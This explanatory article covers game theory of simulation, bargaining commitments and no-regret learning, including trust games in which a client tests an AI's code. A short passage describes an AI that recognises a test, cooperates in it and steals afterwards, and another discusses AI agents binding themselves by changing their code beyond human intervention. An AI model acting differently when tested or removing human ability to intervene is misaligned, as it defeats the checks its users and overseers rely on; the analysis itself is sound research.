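Without simulation there is no deal. The client would trust the company if she expected it to defect less than 20 percent of the time. But if she did trust it, defecting would earn the company $150,000 instead of $25,000.

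Now the company shares part of the AI's code, and for 7,000 dollars the client can hire a programmer to test whether the AI would cooperate. If she always paid for the test, the company would always cooperate, and she could save the 7,000 dollars by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, it would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, each side randomises just enough to keep the other indifferent:

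- Testing saves the client 100,000 dollars whenever the company would have defected. The company defects with probability 0.07, so the test is worth exactly the 7,000 dollars it costs.
- The company gets 25,000 dollars by cooperating. By defecting it gets 150,000 if she doesn't test and nothing if she does. She tests with probability 5/6, so defecting also earns it 25,000 on average.

The client gains 16,250 dollars on average and the company 25,000, while neither would gain anything without a deal. The company earns as much as it would if it always cooperated and the client always trusted it. The client bears the whole cost of the remaining distrust, because she pays for the tests, suffers the occasional theft and misses profits when a test reveals that the AI would defect.

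A lower price for the test doesn't lead her to test more often.

| Cost of the test | Company defects | Client tests | Client's average gain | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% of the time | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% of the time | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% of the time | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |

How often she tests depends on how tempted the company is to defect, which the price of the test doesn't affect. If she tested more often, the company would stop defecting and she would have no reason to test. The price instead affects how often the company defects, because it has to defect just often enough to make the test worth its price. Above $20,000, the test is too expensive to help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation games generally behave like this. As the cost changes, the simulator's behaviour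 stays the same within each of a finite number of ranges, while the other player's changes steadily.

Sharing the code doesn't guarantee a deal. If the client expects the company to defect more than 72 percent of the time, even a 7,000-dollar simulation isn't worth paying for, so she walks away. The company then has no reason to cooperate, so the absence of a deal is also an equilibrium. But when lack of trust is the only obstacle, a cheap enough simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any they could reach without it.

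### When the ability to look hurts

Simulation can also benefit only the player being simulated. In another of their examples, the simulator chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right. The simulator's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player always prefers left. The simulator expects this and plays down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1.

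If she can see his move, he becomes a leader and can do better by playing right. Her best response to right is up, which gives her 1 and him 2.

If simulation is free, the original outcome is still possible: she plays down without looking, and he plays left. But if there is any chance that he will play right by mistake, she has a reason to look, and if she always looks, he has a reason to play right on purpose. If someone pays her to look, only the outcome that is worse for her remains. When simulation costs her 0.2, they may still reach an equilibrium in which she looks half the time and he plays right 90 percent of the time. Her average payoff is then 0.9, less than half of what she would get if she couldn't look.

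A proposer who can read the responder's threshold is in a similar position, though he may escape the harm. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which neither player randomises remains an equilibrium when one player can read the other's strategy, as long as nobody pays him to do so. A proposer who is sure the threshold is 50 can therefore keep offering 50 without reading it, even if reading is free. If someone pays him to read it, he always will, and the responder can set it at 99.

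When interests are strictly opposed, only the simulator can gain from simulation. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins a dollar if they match and loses a dollar if they don't. Without simulation, she loses 80 cents a round on average. If she pays 30 cents to learn the other player's number, she gains 70 cents a round and he loses a dollar.

Both sides lose if their cooperation depends on keeping a secret. In another example, two people can start a business worth 100 to each of them. One of them then locks the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends her to jail. So she doesn't try, and both keep their 100.

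If she can cheaply simulate his choice of password, she can take the money, which gives her 200 and leaves him with −10. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so each misses out on 100. She would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use, even though nobody forces her to use it.

An intermediate simulation cost can also be best. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game whose outcome is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and unfair to the other player if she always does. Since either can refuse to play, they benefit only if simulation has a cost that is not too high.

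### Agents that toss their own coins

In these examples, simulation reveals the exact move, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that the player who simulates learns only the probabilities. A robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, using unpredictable randomness, is then as hard to beat as if that player had never examined it.

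This weaker kind of simulation doesn't help in a simple trust game. Suppose cooperation earns the client and the company $20,000 each, while defection costs her $100,000 and earns the company $100,000. Examining the company's robot costs her $2,000. If a robot that always cooperates wins her trust, so will one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and the company prefers that one because it earns more when the robot defects. The same reasoning then leads to 98 percent, and so on until trusting the robot is barely better for her than walking out.

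That point comes at a cooperation rate of about 83.3 percent. At 83.5 percent, trusting the robot is worth only 200 dollars to the client. If she had already paid 2,000 dollars for the examination, she would still trust the robot, because she couldn't get that money back. But she foresees that the examination would cost her more than she would gain, so she doesn't pay for it, and the two again have no deal.

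A responder with a threshold of 99 has the same difficulty. She leaves the proposer only a dollar, so he would not pay two dollars to learn her threshold.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulating a player's probabilities never makes both sides better off if that player sees the simulator's move before acting and never picks a response when another would be better for both. He can respond as harshly as possible to every move but one, so the simulator chooses the remaining move even if it leaves her with almost nothing.

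The client does better if she has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, without the robot detecting it. She and the company then both gain 10,000 dollars if the robot cooperates, but she loses 25,000 dollars to the company if it defects. She prefers partial trust to full trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88.2 percent of the time. The company wants full trust, so it has to stop lowering the cooperation rate before the deal becomes worthless to her.

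In the resulting equilibrium, the company uses a robot that cooperates slightly more than 88.2 percent of the time, but replaces it about 8 percent of the time with one that always defects. The client examines the robot about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. She gains about $3,400 on average and the company about $17,200.

Simulation can also help two players who need to choose the same project as well as trust each other, because the simulator learns which project the other's robot has picked. It is also safer for secrets than predicting the exact move. If the business partner draws his password at random, examining his robot reveals only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which learning the probabilities helps both sides but predicting the exact move does not. They also prove that deciding whether simulation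 helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

### Fake code and agents that recognise a test

The company in the first trust game could give the client fake code, or change the code after she has tested it. Hardware attestation can help with this. A company may also be unwilling to share the code because it contains trade secrets or private data.

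The test may mislead her even if the code is genuine. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or can't act on what it knows. An AI that recognised the test could cooperate there and steal the money afterwards, so a client who paid $7,000 for the test would have learned nothing. The researchers expect this to become harder to prevent as situations become more complicated and AI agents more capable.

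## What if both sides commit, or one refuses to look?

A responder who binds herself to a high threshold gains only if the proposer is still free to give way. Economists use the Nash demand game, which the mathematician John Nash described in 1953, to study what happens when both sides bind themselves. Two players each demand a share of 100 dollars at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what she asked for. If they add up to more, as when both players have bound themselves to demand 70, both get nothing.

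Suppose each player can either commit to demanding 70 or wait. A player who waits takes the remaining 30 if the other has committed, and they split the money equally if both wait. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 50 | 30 |
| She commits | 70 | 0 |

Each side wants to commit only if the other doesn't. If they can't coordinate on who commits, then in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits 40 percent of the time and averages 42 dollars. In 16 percent of cases, both commit and get nothing.

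### Commitments that may not hold

A bargainer may not know in advance whether her commitment will hold. In 1982 Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this, in which players announce demands before they know what backing down would cost them. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) works through a simple version in which backing down costs a player either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake. Each player learns her own cost only after both have made their demands, and never learns the other's.

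Suppose each player has a 30 percent chance of being bound. Both plan to ask for 50, but one asks for 70 instead. In that case, a player who turns out to be free does best to back down, because the other may be bound.

| Who is bound | Chance | Share of the player who asked for 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 49% | 60 |
| Only she | 21% | 70 |
| Only the other player | 21% | 50 |
| Both | 9% | 0 |

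She averages 54.60 dollars, more than the 50 she would get by asking for half, so two demands of 50 are not an equilibrium. Dutta shows that if the chance of being bound is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. If the chance is higher, an equal split can be stable, but so can incompatible demands, which lead to disagreement whenever both players are bound.

The risk can disappear if both sides learn how much backing down would hurt each of them before they decide whether to do it. Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew at first how the public would react. Hazare's movement then drew so much support that everyone could see he could hardly retreat, and the government gave way.

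In such cases a greedy demand can backfire. Suppose two players are dividing 100 dollars, one demands 80 and the other 60, and backing down costs either of them 25. The player who asked for 60 would get 20 − 25 = −5 by backing down, so he holds firm. The player who asked for 80 would get 40 − 25 = 15, so she gives in. Each player would therefore rather be the one who asked for less. Dutta finds that the players always agree if both face the same cost of backing down, that cost could have been anything from zero to more than the whole sum, and each sees it with a tiny error.

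Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reach a more pessimistic result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, trying to commit slightly lowers a player's payoff, and an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the player demands. Unless success is certain, both players try to commit to taking everything, and they fail to agree whenever both succeed.

The next table leaves out the small cost of trying and assumes that the players split the money equally if both attempts fail.

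| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a clash | Average if both try | Average for a player who waits while the other tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.50 | 45 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.50 | 25 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.50 | 5 |

If neither tried, each would get 50. But trying pays better whatever the other does, so both try.

Perfectly reliable commitments can be less dangerous than ones that might fail. If one player is sure to hold out for all 100 dollars, the other gets nothing whether or not she tries to commit, so she avoids the cost of trying. Ellingsen and Miettinen find two such outcomes, in which one player takes everything, and a third with a high probability of conflict.

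In larger groups, the efficiency of bargaining with commitments depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies players who can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a threshold. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, and efficient equilibria exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient because a proposer can leave out a player who asks for too much.

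### When retreat has a price

Many commitments hold only partly. A union leader who settles for less than he announced may lose some support, and more if he concedes more. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, found that in such a setting a bargainer gets a larger share when each further concession hurts her more.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gives a version that is easy to calculate. If the two players' demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to her own or accepts what the other has left her. When accepting costs each player 1 dollar for every dollar by which their combined demands exceed 100 dollars, they always agree, and either player's share can be anywhere from 33 to 67 dollars. If one player's cost is instead 3 dollars per excess dollar and the other's is still 1, her share lies between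 60 and 80 dollars.

She can't get more than 80, because asking for too much strengthens the other player's commitment. Suppose she demands 90, and he responds by planning to demand 25 instead of 10. Together they demand 15 more than the sum available. Accepting her terms would give him 10 − 15 = −5, so he holds out. Accepting his would give her 75 − 45 = 30, so she gives in, and he gets 25 instead of 10.

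### Waiting for the other side to give in

Two players who have both demanded 70 may also wait for each other to back down. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000 how this can cause long delays if each side might be obstinate, meaning that it would never give in. An ordinary bargainer can then hold out, hoping the other side will think she is obstinate.

Suppose a strike makes any later settlement worth 1 percent less per day. A player who gives in gets 30 dollars, so each day of waiting costs her 30 cents. If the other side gives in first, she gets 40 dollars more. She is indifferent between giving in and waiting if the chance that the other side gives in is 0.75 percent a day. When both sides give in at this rate, half of all strikes last longer than about 46 days. An ordinary player expects to get no more than the 30 dollars she could have had by giving in at once.

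A slightly stronger reputation makes a large difference. If each side starts with a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, an ordinary player averages 30 dollars. If her chance is 10 percent and the other side's is still 1 percent, the other side gives in immediately nine times out of ten, and she averages 66 dollars. In a long strike, the other side would become convinced sooner that she is obstinate, so it has less reason to start one.

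Commitments may also wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both sides begin with incompatible commitments that lapse at random, and they agree once either commitment has lapsed. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

### Who is first when each can predict the other?

When software agents can read each other's policies, the one that commits first is not necessarily the leader. Suppose one program always demands 70, while another reads its opponent's code and plays the best response. The second program gets 30, even if its owner wrote it years earlier. Its owner would do better with a program that demands 70 without reading the other's code, unless the other owner does the same.

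*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warns that this could push AI agents to commit too early. An agent that keeps learning about the others may discover a commitment that makes giving in its best response. An agent that commits before learning about the others can make them give in instead. Each agent therefore gains by committing sooner, even though the group would be better off if they all thought longer first.

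Even agents that mean to be fair could clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands too much, but they use different standards of fairness. For example, suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each agent has committed to the standard that favours it, they can't agree.

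Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early applies even to intelligent agents, before they have done the thinking that would let them foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Some object that ruinous threats are rare among people, and he replies that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, and that others might find the commitment easier to believe and retaliation harder. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents.

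This is an argument rather than an observation of how AI agents behave, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, players can rationally enter a contest that leaves both worse off, but they can't read each other's commitments before making their own. Agents that could do so would have a chance to avoid the clash.

### Commitments with conditions

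One way to avoid incompatible commitments is to make a commitment depend on what the other side has committed to. A bargainer could bind herself to demand 70, or 30 if the other side is bound to demand 70. This rule avoids a conflict with someone who always demands 70. But if both sides use it, each demand depends on the other, and the rules don't determine who gets 70.

Adam Kalai and co-authors studied such conditional commitments in 2010. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, point out that these conditions can refer to one another endlessly, and that the agents have to reveal their commitment strategies. In their scheme, each agent proposes only its next action. If every agent accepts the joint plan, the proposals bind. Otherwise, the agents remain free to act as they choose. Two proposals of 70 would then do no damage, but the players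 would still have to divide the money.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs that can read each other. He called the stable outcomes program equilibria. Suppose both players submit a program that demands 50 if the other program is identical and 100 otherwise. Each gets 50, and a player who switches to any other program gets nothing.

Similar programs could support a split of 90 and 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the players still have to agree on a division, as with the conditional devices described earlier. If one player submits a program for an equal split and the other submits one for a split of 60 and 40, both programs demand 100 and neither player gets anything.

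### Making a clash less costly

Players who can't agree on a division might still agree to make a clash less harmful. But this can leave them worse off if it changes what they demand. In the game at the start of this section, suppose a mediator guarantees each player 30 dollars if they clash. Committing to 70 then never earns less than waiting, so both commit, and each gets 30 instead of an average of 42.

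In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed "safe Pareto improvements", which are meant to avoid this. The players replace their game with one that has the same strategic structure, but in which every outcome is at least as good for both players as its counterpart in the original, as with the lottery in the seaway dispute.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's new version adds payments between the players. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers each choose to dare or swerve.

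| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The improvement comes from the second player's option to concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and her nothing. She would never normally do this. In the new game, the players write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of acting on it. If only the first writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve.

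The method needs some unused gain, and dividing 100 dollars offers very little. Splits of 70–30 and 30–70 already use the whole sum, so neither can be made better for one player without making it worse for the other. A rescaling that leaves payoffs of 70 and 30 unchanged must also leave a payoff of zero unchanged, so it can't improve the outcome of a clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the two players agree to collect the 100 dollars after a clash on paper and give it to an outsider. If the outsider expects a clash 16 percent of the time, he might pay them up to 16 dollars in advance for this agreement. If he pays the full 16, each player gets 8 dollars extra whatever happens, which leaves their incentives unchanged and raises the average from 42 to 50. He would pay less if he suspected they had already settled in private.

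*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that renegotiate. If their original choices would lead to a wasteful result, the programs replace it with one that is at least as good for everyone. In all these schemes, both sides must accept the arrangement before either is irrevocably bound to something else.

### Commitments that bind after a delay

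*Boomerang*, a protocol posted online, would give bargainers time to undo a clash. Agents would publish their commitments in a shared, timestamped registry, such as a blockchain. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed period, and its owner could withdraw it until then. Only the agent that published later could make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose one agent commits to demanding 70, and a moment later another does the same because the news hasn't reached it yet. The second agent can file the decision "if the other keeps its demand, withdraw mine" and take 30. The first agent has no reason to withdraw, since it knows the second can still adapt. Both file their decisions in encrypted form, and anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so neither agent can use the waiting period to start another race.

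Moving first is still an advantage under this protocol, but a tie no longer ruins both sides. The main difficulty is that an agent can commit outside the registry. A commenter on the proposal objected that a first mover would prefer a commitment that binds at once, and the proposal's author accepts that getting everyone to use the registry would take a lot of cooperation. An agent could also announce its decision and pay a reliable proxy to file it, which would make the decision credible too early.

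### Refusing to look

A bargainer can also defend herself against a commitment by making sure she won't see it. Suppose the first player in the demand game names his demand, and the second sees it before naming hers. He can then take 99 dollars and leave her one, as in the ultimatum game without commitment.

Now suppose she publicly gives up the chance to see his demand before he makes it. Her demand can no longer depend on his, so he can't make her settle for less by asking for more. They are in effect moving at the same time, and any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium. If both expect an equal split, she gets 50 dollars instead of one.

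Refusing to look works only if he knows she won't look. If he can't tell, her choice has no effect on his demand, and she might as well look and ask for whatever is left. He expects her to do that, so he demands 99. Refusing to look also fails if he has already bound himself to 99, because her demand of 50 would then leave both with nothing.

Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested this in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* with 254 participants in Copenhagen. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds and divided 100 points with a randomly chosen partner in each. In three versions of the game, the second player chose whether to see the first player's demand. In the first version, he learned her choice before making his demand. In the second, she also chose beforehand, but he didn't learn her choice. In the third, she chose after he had made his demand. Another group played a version in which the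 second player always saw the demand.

| Version | Second players who didn't look | Their average points without looking | Their average points after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows her choice | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| He doesn't know her choice | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| She chooses after his demand | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |

When the first player knew that the second wouldn't look, he asked for exactly 50 points in about 90 percent of cases. When he knew that she would look, he asked for 63 on average, far less than the 99 that theory predicts.

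Participants took time to learn this. In the version where the first player knew whether the second would look, the share of second players who refused rose from less than 40 percent at the start to more than 85 percent toward the end, increasing by about 3.5 percentage points a round. Players who had earned more by not looking were more likely to do it again. In the other two versions, looking was the better choice, and most players chose it from the beginning. An earlier report on the experiment, *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), attributes the difference to a habit of treating information as good, which serves people well in most everyday decisions.

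The second player's gain left the first player's average almost unchanged, at 46.1 points when she didn't look and 45.9 when she did. Her looking didn't raise his average because players who saw a large demand often asked for more than it left them. In the version where the second player always looked, about 22 percent asked for more than the remaining 35 points after a demand of 65, and 70 percent asked for more than the remaining 20 after a demand of 80. Refusing to look removed most of these clashes. It might help less in a dispute with no obvious equal split, where two people who can't see each other's demands would find it harder to choose matching ones.

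Ignorance about the situation itself can also help. Suppose two partners don't know which of two equally likely projects they have. Cheating would earn one of them $10 in the first project and cost her $20 in the second. If she finds out which project it is, she will cheat if it's the first, so her partner has reason to distrust her. If he knows she hasn't found out, he can trust her, because cheating would cost her $5 on average.

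Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, ran laboratory experiments on this kind of choice. They showed pairs of participants two games and let each participant decide whether to learn, at no cost, which one they were about to play. Each participant was told the other's decision before the game began. In some cases both games involved common interests, in some both involved conflicting interests, and in others there was one of each. Participants recognised that declining the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and they declined it about as theory predicts.

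## What happens when the same policy is met again and again?

A bargainer who makes many deals reveals part of her policy without publishing it, because others can see what she has accepted and refused. Her past refusals can serve as a commitment, but if she is a buyer, her purchases also show how much she is willing to pay.

### Reputation as commitment

Suppose a responder plays the 100-dollar ultimatum game repeatedly, each time with a new proposer who knows how she answered every earlier offer. Proposers think there is a 1 percent chance that she is bound to refuse any offer below 80 dollars. She is not bound, but she can still refuse every such offer, as a bound responder would.

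If every responder would accept 80 dollars, a proposer can keep 20 for certain, so he offers less than 80 only if he thinks the responder is at least 20 percent likely to accept. A proposer who makes a lower offer therefore thinks a refusal is at most 80 percent likely, while a bound responder would be certain to refuse. Each refusal raises the estimated chance that she is bound by a factor of at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. Twenty refusals are enough to raise it from 1 percent to above 80 percent, and after that no proposer offers less than 80.

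She therefore loses at most 20 rounds. If a dollar in the next round is worth 99 cents to her now, this strategy is worth at least as much as receiving 65 dollars every round. At 99.9 cents, that figure rises to 78 dollars, but at 90 cents it falls to about 10. The proposers' initial suspicion matters less than her patience. Even if they initially see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is bound, she needs at most 30 refusals.

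Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general version of this for a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. If her opponents see any chance that she always plays her best non-random commitment, her payoff in every Nash equilibrium is above a bound that approaches the value of that commitment as she becomes more patient. If they are instead certain that she is an ordinary player, she may end up with any payoff above a minimum when she is patient (Manea 2016, *Reputation*).

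A reputation can form only if opponents give the player a chance to show what she would do. In the example of the AI that manages savings, clients who distrust the company walk away, so they never learn whether its AI would have cooperated. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when players don't move simultaneously, because observers may be unable to tell different strategies apart.

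The relationship may also end too soon, a problem that *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines. If each refusal had a 10 percent chance of driving away all future proposers, the responder would have only a 12 percent chance of still receiving proposals after 20 refusals. And if the other side is patient too, both may hold out to build a reputation, as in the long strikes described earlier.

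### The ratchet effect

Suppose a buyer can rent a machine in each of two months, and it is worth 100 dollars a month to her. Renting it out costs the seller nothing. He knows that 30 percent of buyers value it at 100 dollars a month and the rest at 40, but he doesn't know which kind she is. He sets a new price each month and remembers whether she rented before. Both have a discount factor of 0.9.

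If he asks for 60 dollars in the first month, she would gain 40 by accepting. But only a buyer with the higher valuation would pay 60, so he would then charge her 100 in the second month and she would gain nothing more. If all such buyers refuse, he learns nothing and charges 40 in the second month, because renting to everyone at 40 earns more than renting to 30 percent of buyers at 100. Refusing is therefore worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 dollars to her now, which is more than the 40 she would gain by accepting, so she refuses. The most she would pay in the first month is 46.

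Economists call this the ratchet effect. Hart and Tirole analysed it in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988) for a buyer and seller in a long relationship. Trade gradually reveals how much the buyer values the good, and the two may be unable to promise not to use this information.

In this example, the seller does best by charging 40 dollars in both months, which is worth 76 dollars to him. A buyer with the higher valuation gains 114 dollars. If the seller knew that buyers accept any price up to their valuation, he would charge 100 dollars in the first month, see who paid, and then charge each buyer her full valuation. That would be worth 82.20 dollars to him on average, and the buyers would gain nothing.

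If there were a third month, a buyer with the higher valuation would refuse any first price above 40, so no first price would separate the two kinds of buyer. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found a similar result for incentive schemes that a principal revises after seeing how an agent performs. No first-period scheme gets agents to fully reveal their ability, and many agents of different ability behave alike.

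### How learning rules work

Software that buys or bids often tries different actions and repeats those that have worked well, instead of reasoning about the future like this. Computer scientists judge such a learning rule by its regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines regret as the difference between the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight and the rule's total payoff, divided by the number of rounds. A rule is "no-regret" if its regret shrinks toward zero however the other side behaves.

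One such rule is exponential weights. It gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a fixed factor for every unit of payoff the action would have earned. With ten possible bids, payoffs between $0 and $1, and 10,000 rounds, the bound in Hartline's review limits average regret to about 3 cents a round.

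In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) call a learning rule "mean-based" if it almost never picks an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of the best action. Exponential weights and several other common rules are mean-based. They studied no-regret buyers partly because earlier work had found that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning.

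### A price path that exploits a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues use an example with one seller and one buyer, scaled here to 1,200 rounds and prices in dollars. In each round, the seller has one item to sell, which costs the seller nothing. The buyer's valuation changes from round to round and is 25 dollars half the time, 50 a quarter of the time and 100 a quarter of the time. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 25 dollars a round on average, or 30,000 in total.

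Suppose the buyer's program can bid 100 or stay out, and keeps a separate record of how each choice has paid at each valuation. A seller who knows that it is mean-based can proceed as follows:

1. In rounds 1 to 600, a bid of 100 wins the item for free, so the program learns to bid 100 at every valuation.
2. From round 601, a bid of 100 costs 100 dollars. The program keeps bidding because bidding still has a better total record than staying out, even when the item is worth only 25 dollars.
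3. At about round 800, the program has lost all it had gained at a valuation of 25, and it stops bidding at that valuation. It continues to pay 100 dollars at the other two.

| Valuation | Gain from free items | Loss on each later purchase | Gain used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7,500 | 75 | round 800 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 50 | round 1,200 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 0 | never |

The seller makes about 200 paid sales between rounds 601 and 800 and another 200 after that. He earns $40,000, a third more than he would with the best fixed price.

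The program still has no regret. At valuations of 25 and 50 it ends with nothing, which is what it would have earned by always staying out. Stopping at round 600 would have earned it much more, but regret is measured only against taking the same action in every round.

The seller can add more possible bids, each with its own free and expensive periods, so that the program buys in every round but gains almost nothing. His revenue then approaches 50 dollars a round, the average value of the item. The same scheme works for any distribution of valuations, so he only needs to know how the buyer learns.

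A program that never bids above its valuation would avoid this trap but could still overpay. Suppose winners pay their bids, a bid of 50 always wins, and a bid of 25 wins only after round 400. When the item is worth 100, bidding 50 gains 50 dollars a round from the start. Bidding 25 would gain 75, but only from round 401, so its total doesn't catch up until round 1,200. The program therefore pays 50 whenever the item is worth 100, and the seller earns 35,000 dollars.

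Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to overpay isn't necessarily irrational, because the buyer can't know whether the high prices are permanent or an anomaly. They also leave open whether an exploitable rule could sometimes benefit the person using it. In the first example, the buyer gains 15,000 dollars in total, compared with 30,000 at a fixed price of 25, 15,000 at 50 and nothing at 100. The seller earns the same profit at all three fixed prices, so whether the scheme hurts the buyer depends on which one the seller would otherwise have chosen.

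### Learning rules that resist

In the example, the program could have learned from its own behaviour at a lower valuation. If it had stopped bidding at a valuation of 50 as soon as it stopped at a valuation of 25, it would have kept 5,000 dollars of its gain. Braverman and colleagues designed a rule that makes this comparison as well as the usual one. The seller can't earn noticeably more against this rule than he would with the best fixed price.

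*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) gives a more general remedy for single-item auctions. Any no-regret rule gains this protection if it learns to bid based on a valuation's rank in the distribution instead of the valuation itself. The protection holds even if the seller changes the auction format between rounds, as long as bidding more never lowers the chance of winning and buyers can stay out.

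*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the question to other two-player games. Under mild conditions, a player who faces any no-regret learner can earn almost as much per round as a Stackelberg leader. She plays her best commitment every round, adjusted slightly to break ties, and the learner comes to play his best response even if she announces nothing.

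She can sometimes do better than a leader by changing her strategy partway through. The next table shows a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with her payoff listed first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| She plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

She wants to play bottom while he plays right, but if she commits to bottom more than half the time, he prefers middle. So her best commitment earns her nothing.

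Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and he uses a mean-based rule. She plays top for the first 500 rounds, and he learns to play left. When she switches to bottom, left loses its lead after about 50 rounds. Middle has a total of −500 from the first half and doesn't return to zero until the end, so he plays right until then. She gets 2 in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

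He ends with a total of about zero, and no single move played in every round would have earned him more. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) uses the same example to argue that a learner can be exploitable without suffering regret. But he would have gained 450 by playing middle in the 450 rounds when he played right.

A stricter standard, called no-swap-regret, catches this mistake. It compares what the learner earned in all the rounds where it chose a given move with what another move would have earned in those rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg payoff against a learner who meets this standard. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner who has only two moves or whose interests are strictly opposed to the other player's. Hartline describes a known method for turning any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one.

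The protection can fail when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) considers sellers in an online marketplace whose owner may try to manipulate them. Even if each seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may be able to exploit them jointly. Some rules protect the whole group, but under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can carry them out. The leader's guarantee can also fail. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which she earns less than her Stackelberg payoff.

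Leading a learner is also harder when the leader doesn't know the learner's payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that a no-swap-regret learner can act as if he had different payoffs. He punishes the leader whenever she plays her best commitment, until she gives it up.

### A buyer whose valuation doesn't change

In Braverman and colleagues' model, the buyer gets a new valuation every round, so her past purchases give no information about her next valuation. In *Robust Learning with Private Information*, Okumura (2025) combines learning with the ratchet effect by giving the buyer a single valuation for the whole relationship.

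Suppose the buyer values the good at either 40 or 100 dollars, and the seller knows her program's learning rule. He first asks for 70. Her program gradually learns to buy at that price if her valuation is 100 and to refuse if it is 40. Once the seller can tell which it is, he charges a dollar less than her valuation, 99 or 39, for the remaining rounds. The program learns to accept because buying still gains it a dollar. If the relationship is long, the test takes up little of it, and the seller gets nearly all the gains from trade.

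Okumura proves that every no-regret rule allows this, including those with no swap regret. Any such rule must respond well to a price that stays fixed for a long time, and its response reveals the valuation.

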